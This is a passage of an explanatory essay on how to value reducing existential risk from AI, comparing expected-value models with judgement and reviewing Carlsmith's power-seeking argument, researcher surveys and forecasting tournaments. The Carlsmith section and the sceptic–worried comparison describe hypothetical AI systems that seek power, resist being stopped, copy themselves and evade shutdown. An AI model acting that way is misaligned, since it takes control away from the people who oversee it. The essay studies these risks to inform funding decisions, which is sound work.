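# Estimating the value of reducing existential risk from AI: expected-value models and qualitative judgement

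## What is being estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) separates two routes to disaster. People could use a powerful system to design, say, a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a system much more capable than humans could itself become the threat. Donors and governments can pay for work that might make either outcome less likely, such as technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who pays for such work, the largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026.

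That money has other uses, so someone has to estimate what a lower risk is worth. Some people build an expected-value model, an explicit calculation that combines stated probabilities and payoffs. Others rely on qualitative judgement, weighing reasons and evidence to reach an overall verdict without a single formula that determines the answer.

### Existential risk

Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. The event itself is an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "existential risk", applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

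Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe, but Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes three others. Humanity might survive but stagnate forever, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might reach technological maturity in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed. Or it might reach it without such flaws and later ruin its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example that would count even if nobody died, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and most future people live badly. She also points out that the catastrophe is humanity ending early, not ending at all, since physics guarantees that it will end some day.

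Definitions like these directly affect the numbers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. The second figure is fifty times the first, but the two are consistent because humanity would probably recover from most such wars. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey that asked machine-learning researchers for the probability that AI causes either extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Multiplying the answer by the world's population to estimate expected deaths would wrongly assume that disempowerment always kills everyone.

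### Expected value and the basic formula

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of a raffle for a $10,000 car, with 500 tickets sold at $10 each. A ticket has a 1 in 500 chance of winning the car and otherwise wins nothing, so its expected value is $20, twice its price. The $20 is an average over many such bets, not an amount any buyer receives, and a person who kept making them would probably come out ahead.

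GiveWell uses the same reasoning for real grants. It has recommended funding treatment for children with parasitic worms, even though it thinks the treatment most likely does little or nothing for their later incomes, because the pills are cheap and there is a small chance of a large effect. Projects to reduce existential risk are an extreme case. Each has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe but would save a vast amount if it did, and no one can repeat the gamble many times.

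For a risk, the calculation starts from expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if the event happens. A project is then worth the amount by which it shrinks that product. If it leaves the size of the loss alone and changes only the probability,

value of a project = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value of what would be lost.

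The reduction is the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if nobody carries out the project, minus the probability if somebody does. Some projects, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover after a disaster, reduce the loss from a catastrophe rather than its probability, and the formula needs a further term for them.

None of this assigns a value to the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the identity separates likelihood from severity "without calibrating either". Severity depends partly on ethics. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, early extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves notes that some other views give a much less clear answer, and a few people think it would be no loss at all.

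Even if the estimate is positive, a project is worth funding only if it would do more good than the best alternative use of the same money.

The example grant is an invented case in which a donor can spend $10 million on an AI safety research programme. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the donor turns the programme down, the money goes to the best global health charities, which can save a life for about $5,000, so it saves 2,000 people. The $5,000 is a rounded figure within the range in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), which gives estimates for four programmes, from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bed nets against malaria.

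Suppose the programme lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only people now alive, and each life equally, it saves 8,200 lives in expectation, far more than the alternative. If the true reduction is one in ten million, it saves 820, fewer than the alternative. Nobody can tell by looking at a research programme which of those two figures is nearer the truth, and much of the disagreement about method is about how to handle that uncertainty.

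### Who is asking

The donor in the example wants to know whether to fund AI safety at all. Answering that requires the whole formula, because the donor can't compare bed nets and AI research on a common scale until someone has estimated the value of both.

A grantmaker whose budget is already set aside for AI risk has an easier calculation. If two research programmes would help prevent the same catastrophe, the value of what would be lost is the same for both and cancels out, so the grantmaker can rank them by risk reduction per dollar without judging how much the future matters. The grantmaker then compares each project with the bar, which is the return on the last project to receive money. A staff member at Coefficient Giving, answering a reader of the 2026 recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explained that some good organisations still have funding gaps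 partly because they could spend more money usefully, but not usefully enough to clear that bar.

People who mix up these two questions can go wrong by a factor of thousands. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects prices that people have put on one basis point of existential risk, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) once arrived at about $20 billion, roughly the price at which reducing the risk would still compare well with giving to global health. NunoSempere estimates that a funder already committed to the field should aim to pay about $5.4 million. This estimate assumes that it would be a good outcome if the field spent all its money, between $3 billion and $15 billion by NunoSempere's estimate, and thereby removed the entire risk, estimated at 7% to 30%. Both inputs are subjective, and the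 money has grown since the piece was first written, so the exact figure matters less than the size of the gap. NunoSempere compares this to a pair of headphones worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who would still be foolish to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500.

Governments have a third problem, which is deciding how much to spend in total. Jones admits he first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics. He answers it by multiplying the size of the risk by the value of the lives at stake and by how much the risk responds to spending. This last factor matters more for a government than for a small donor, because the first billion dollars may achieve much more than the fiftieth. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones could not name the right amount, but he gave an answer that is enough for some purposes: it is "way bigger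 than anything we're spending now".

A government also spends other people's money. Shulman and Thornley argue that it cannot base its policy on the value of countless future generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what present citizens would pay for their own safety. A private donor doesn't need voters' approval and can count the value of future generations.

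These roles overlap in practice. Coefficient Giving funds both AI work and global health, and in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) it set its bar for health grants at one year of healthy life per $100. It explained that it compares this bar with GiveWell's because, if one pot of money is doing more good at the margin than another, moving dollars to it does more good at no extra cost. GiveWell (2026) adjusts its bar to the money available, and this year, with more coming in, it lowered the bar from eight times its benchmark to six. The next life saved may therefore cost somewhat more than the averages on its website, so the $5,000 figure may slightly overstate how much good the alternative to the example grant would do.

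### From formula to judgement

Nobody has observed human extinction, so nobody can check an estimate of this kind directly. Shulman and Thornley use a looser standard, an event that kills at least 5 billion people, but that has never happened either, so they have no long-run frequency to work from. They rely instead on near-misses, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for assigning a probability to AI risk. Experiments cannot help because, as NunoSempere remarks, we cannot start up several worlds and try a different policy in each. Bostrom observed in 2002 that betting on human extinction would be foolish because no winner could ever collect. Survival would not settle much either. If one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 0.1%, both expect humanity to survive, so its survival would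 be only weak evidence about whose estimate is better.

The probabilities in the formula are therefore degrees of belief, given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk for the people who had to decide. Possible views on how far a decision should rest on such probabilities form a scale.

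At one end, people take the formula literally. The best-known example is in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 future lives are possible. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8 as a probability, is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^-8 lives, or 100 million. Even Bostrom treats the resulting priority on reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb and not an absolute principle, so fewer people take the formula literally than critics sometimes suggest.

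GiveWell sits a step along. Its models multiply the burden of a problem by the effect of a programme and divide by the cost, but its staff correct the inputs before they trust the output. In GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, they describe cutting the main trial result on deworming and adult income by 87%, because no other study had replicated it and it looked implausibly large. They then consider things outside the model, such as expert opinion and an organisation's track record. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures the most important single input to its decisions and warns in the same document that readers should not take them literally. (A short exercise called *GiveWell for AI safety* tried to carry this approach over to AI safety organisations.)

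Further along the scale, evaluators score each project on several criteria, perhaps from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent, and favour those that do well on most of them. Scoring imposes some consistency, but it also compresses large differences in value. NunoSempere objects that a project with twice the score is not necessarily twice as valuable. At the far end, an experienced grantmaker reads a proposal and decides by unaided judgement. NunoSempere reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants in this area, spends around an hour on each. Methods further along the scale are not necessarily worse. NunoSempere, who favours numerical estimates, advises against scoring rubrics altogether but accepts expert intuition "in moderation".

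Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and had objected as early as 2011 to taking rough estimates at face value, gave the fullest account of the difference between the two approaches in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might make space colonisation slightly more likely. Someone who reasons in a single chain estimates how many lives each would save per dollar, then cuts the space estimate by 95% out of distrust and by a further 75%, 80% and 95% for various weaknesses. Together these discounts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still comes out ahead because the initial number of future lives was so large. Someone who weighs several perspectives counts the same calculation as one point in favour of the space charity. The vaccination charity is the better organisation,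 similar charities have a better record, and expert opinion favours it. These points deserve more confidence than the calculation, so this person chooses the vaccination charity.

Both people have calculated an expected value. They disagree about how much a very uncertain estimate, however large, should influence the final decision. Karnofsky therefore warns against treating the dispute as one between calculation and intuition.

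The first argument for models is that they set out each assumption separately, so a critic can attack the weakest. They also account for scale, whereas people reasoning without a model tend to react to a million deaths much as they do to a thousand. Karnofsky prefers judgement for final decisions, but he thought the world needed more explicit modelling because a chain of reasoning can reach a true conclusion that convention would have ruled out. He first dismissed the long-term case for worrying about global catastrophes as naive, then came to accept it in roughly this way.

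Karnofsky's case for judgement begins with the point that a single error can ruin an estimate built from a chain of probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson once defended having one's body frozen after death by listing ten conditions for success, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should be 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition, the result is worthless, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error. Judgement can also draw on evidence that is hard to put into a formula, such as a sense that plans of a certain type tend to go badly for unforeseen reasons. But outsiders can hardly inspect someone's judgement. Karnofsky concedes that he often finds it hard to say which considerations he is weighing, or why he trusts them as much as he does.

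Models only partly avoid this problem. In the example grant, the donor who enters "one in a million" in a spreadsheet is also using judgement, about a quantity nobody has directly experienced. Karnofsky doubts that guessing such a number is any more reliable than guessing at the decision as a whole. He argues from experience rather than from a measured result, but his doubt still means that the modeller should explain where the inputs come from.

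## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and how such forecasts have turned out

If the donor treats the example grant as removing a fixed share of the risk, its value is proportional to the baseline risk. Suppose the grant would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of human extinction. Counting only people now alive, it would save 41,000 lives in expectation if the baseline risk is 5%, but only 820 if the baseline risk is 0.1%, fewer than the 2,000 that the health charities would save. Thoughtful people have given both estimates of the risk, and some have given estimates well above 5%.

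There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people have estimated the probability of one by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, surveying AI researchers, and running forecasting tournaments. The largest tournament also included questions about events only a few years away, and some of those forecasts have now proved right or wrong.

### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, splits one route to disaster into six premises. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that accurately model what they could do with power over people. Because power helps with almost any objective, a system of this kind with the wrong objectives, unlike a leaking nuclear plant, would have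 a reason to gain power and to work against anyone trying to stop it.

Each premise covers the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that building such systems becomes possible and affordable, and an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gives a 40% chance to the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy. Developers do not directly choose the objectives that training produces, but he thinks that selecting hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

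The fourth premise, at 65%, is that some deployed systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning first. He also expects the less responsible developers to press ahead anyway, and others to follow so as not to fall behind. The fifth, at 40%, is that the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still a long way from losing control of the world. Finally, he gives 95% to the claim that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Then

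0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he entered low and high values for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he acknowledges that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" would be harder for critics to dispute.

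Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their median estimates from May 2023 with his original figures.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
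|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
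| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They therefore thought the dangerous situation twice as likely to arise, but much less likely to end in disaster. Their probability for the fifth premise alone was one-eighth of his. Their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral opinion about whether a future shaped by AI systems would be bad, and Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on that. If they had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their probabilities for all the premises would still have been only 0.5%.

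Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about whether people would contain AI systems that had begun to cause serious harm. They could not have identified this disagreement from their estimates of 5% and 0.2% alone. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' written reasons and changed his estimate only a little. He accepted that their lower numbers were some evidence against his own, but he was unsure how far a record on short-range questions carries over to forecasts about 2070.

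### Why the product may be too low

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole argument directly and gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' individual products. The rest may come from a bias that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is about 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 26%. Adding more premises lowers the result further. Forecasters also find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The probability of the fifth premise, for example, is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage that nobody managed to prevent. Someone who pictures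 today's world instead will probably put the chance of losing control too low.

The conclusion might also be true even if one of the premises is false, for instance if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith acknowledges each of these problems and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for the last one.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks what would have to happen for humanity to suffer a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a complaint by the AI researcher Nate Soares that separate routes lead to disaster, so a single chain misses some of them. If safety is the outcome that needs several things to go right, multiplying cautious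 probabilities in the same way makes safety look improbable. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether the chain ends in catastrophe or in safety.

Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, and then as a list of ways humanity could avoid the disaster. He got a risk of about 5% each time, but he admits he was already used to his original numbers, so this is a weak check. He also points out that shortening an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a bias in one method does not prove that another method is better.

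Asking forecasters directly also produces unstable estimates. In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that AI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance, over a longer period. Someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" from this project could fairly cite 0.2%, 1% or 2.4%.

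Very small estimates have a further weakness. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of particle accelerators as their main case. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

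Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Refining the original calculation would not reduce this added risk. It would fall only with more confidence in the argument itself, for example because a second team reached the same answer by a different method.

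Because the superforecasters' estimate is as high as 0.2%, this correction is modest. If there is a 10% chance that the six premises badly misdescribe the problem, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total rises to about 0.7%. Both inputs are guesses, so the floor also rests on judgement. An estimate of 5% has no such floor, because discovering a flaw could raise or lower it. Carlsmith suspects that visions of the future as specific as his generally turn out wrong. He also notes that most of the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

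### Surveying AI researchers

A survey avoids relying on one author's chain of premises. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. Participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. At least 10% was the answer from 38% of participants.

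The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team in which the median was 2%. These numbers are striking because the respondents have no obvious reason to alarm the public about their own field. However, they are not the baseline risks that the formula needs, because they are conditional on the advanced machines existing, they have no time limit, and "extremely bad" could cover outcomes other than extinction.

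AI Impacts also asked more directly about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, giving different groups one of three wordings. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. One wording covered such an outcome from any advance in AI, while another covered only cases in which people failed to control AI systems. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet 51% of those asked about the narrower event gave it at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the broader one. The gap is small enough to be chance, but respondents apparently lowered their answers little, if at all, when the question covered fewer disasters.

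Their dates for future AI were even less stable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. On the question about tasks, participants who named a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

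Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that worried people were keener to answer. They also caution that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a small group, but much weaker evidence that the right figure is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

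### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to combine expertise with forecasting skill. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

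The organisers knew that this was an awkward use of a tournament. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Because forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 could not be scored in time to reward the forecasters, the institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what the other participants would say.

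Grace and colleagues reproduce the tournament report's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
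| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The intervals describe uncertainty about each group's median, given how few people were in it, rather than how unsure the forecasters themselves were. The 0.75% figure therefore does not represent the highest risk a superforecaster would consider possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median probabilities of extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The medians were 20% and 9% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two groups disagreed most about AI. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for nuclear war and engineered disease, which suggests that forecasts depend on a general sense of how fragile the world is, as well as on beliefs about any one technology.

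Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have sought evidence for what they already believed, more so on questions where the result was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

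Some participants blame the tournament. One, commenting on Carlsmith's post, recalled that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised doubts about who took part. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. The 3% may therefore not represent the opinion of AI experts at large, though it is not far from the survey medians.

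In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The institute's research director describes the outcome in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the worried group put it at about 25%, 250 times as high. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the participants largely understood one another's arguments, but their estimates had hardly converged.

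The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. It found that learning the answer to the most useful single question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. Both groups would be alarmed if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and it would raise their risk estimate tenfold, to 1%.

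The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer horizons. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, a category that included the death of half of humanity, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing, which matters to the donor because research paid for today is worth less if the danger is centuries away and later generations will have better tools.

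The format of a question can affect estimates more than any of these arguments. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who gave the chance of extinction as odds produced estimates around a million times lower than those who used percentages. An institute employee, replying to readers of the announcement, expected the format to affect experts and practised forecasters less, but had no measurement of how much less. Karger says in the interview that nobody yet knows a good way to elicit forecasts of very improbable events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

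### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also covers three standard tests of language models: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU), and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY).

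| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen, and these four results are not independent, since they all stem from the same surge in language models. Still, every error was in the same direction, and someone who relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have been badly unprepared for the AI of 2025.

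The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but it came only in AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

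Individual forecasters did clearly better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and such questions favour simple rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, and no evidence that they beat the trend. A donor who wants a forecast of AI progress should therefore prefer a group's median to any one person's view, and compare it with an extrapolation of the recent trend.

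The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This could change, since the comparison rests on 38 questions and most of the century is still to come. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. At present nobody can dismiss either the worried participants or the sceptics as poor forecasters.

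The errors about AI progress do not necessarily mean that the risk is higher. In the exercise on Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters already thought dangerous systems more likely than he did, and their total was low because they were confident that people would contain the damage. High scores on mathematics tests are little evidence of whether people would. But if sceptics mainly believe that the danger is far off, faster progress should worry them.

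In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% if they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that superforecasters in the same survey put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. As a rough guide, someone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, but otherwise accepts the superforecasters' reasoning, should raise their estimate to about 1%. That is roughly four times the original figure but still below the AI experts' 3%.

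### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the early results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.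 On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching 80% success on METR's tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2028. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than 80% success on METR's tasks, so the forecasts may still hold, though the experts' date looks late.

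The panel also forecast AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and expected it in 2047.

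Hadshar reports that in 2022 superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and domain experts expected it in 2046, the reverse of the order on the newer panel's questions. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, compared with 9% from domain experts, only five of whom answered. The definitions and the people differ from the newer panel's, so these figures don't show exactly how much anyone changed their mind.

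A better comparison uses panellists who answered the same question twice, in 2025 and again nine months later. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so both groups moved in the direction that events have taken.

The panel's answers need careful interpretation because some questions, like the one about AGI, ask what the panellists themselves will later judge to be true. After the launch, a critic who writes as titotal found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had handled a question of this type. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it revised its report. The 2026 survey did not ask about extinction. The donor therefore has recent forecasts of AI capabilities, but the best-known group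 estimates of extinction risk date from 2022 and 2023, before most of the progress that surprised the forecasters.

### Whether such probabilities can guide decisions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not act on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters of AI extinction have only their own judgement to draw on, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor an established theory. Insurers, by contrast, can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics.

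They argue that a forecaster's general record cannot fill the gap, because it consists mostly of questions about much more ordinary events. Common scoring methods also barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. Under the usual rule, which squares the error, a forecaster who gives 1% to something that does not happen loses 0.0001 points, while one who correctly gave it one in a million loses practically nothing. That difference in score disappears among the errors on other questions, but the difference in probability would change the value of the example grant by a factor of 10,000.

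Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine, and that a contested guess does not qualify. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

The evidence from the tournament supports much of this. Its participants could not persuade each other, their accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, and the public's answers differed by a factor of a million depending on the question format. Nobody knows the baseline risk well enough to report a single estimate to two significant figures.

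The usual reply is that a decision still depends on a probability even when people refuse to state one. Karger argues in the interview that people making choices about complex subjects already rely on their own or others' forecasts, usually without stating them. A committee that holds hearings on AI risk has assumed that the risk is large enough to matter, and publishing a number at least lets others argue that it is too high. Carlsmith likewise writes that our actions express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast.

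This reply is correct, but a decision implies only that the probability lies on one side of a threshold. In the example, where the programme removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, the grant saves more lives than the health charities if the baseline risk is above about 0.24%. A donor who turns it down for that reason is betting that the risk is lower, whether or not anyone writes the figure down. The bet may be a bad one, and having to make it gives the donor no better information.

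Disagreement between forecasters affects the funding decision only when their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. The AI experts' 3% and the surveyed researchers' 5% are far above 0.24%, the superforecasters' 0.38% is only just above it, and the sceptics' 0.1% is below it, so the decision depends on whose forecast the donor uses. If the programme could remove one thousandth of the risk, the threshold would fall to 0.024%, and all of these estimates would support funding it. Jones's starting figure of 1% supports funding at either threshold. This comparison can be enough for a donor spending private money to act on. A government that wants to restrict AI development still has to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the people who bear the burden may reasonably reject every one of these forecasts.

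## Estimating how much a project lowers the risk

So far, we have assumed that the example grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. This number has less evidence behind it than any other in the formula. Randomised trials, the first of ten strategies that NunoSempere reviews for estimating such effects, are impossible because there is only one world to experiment on.

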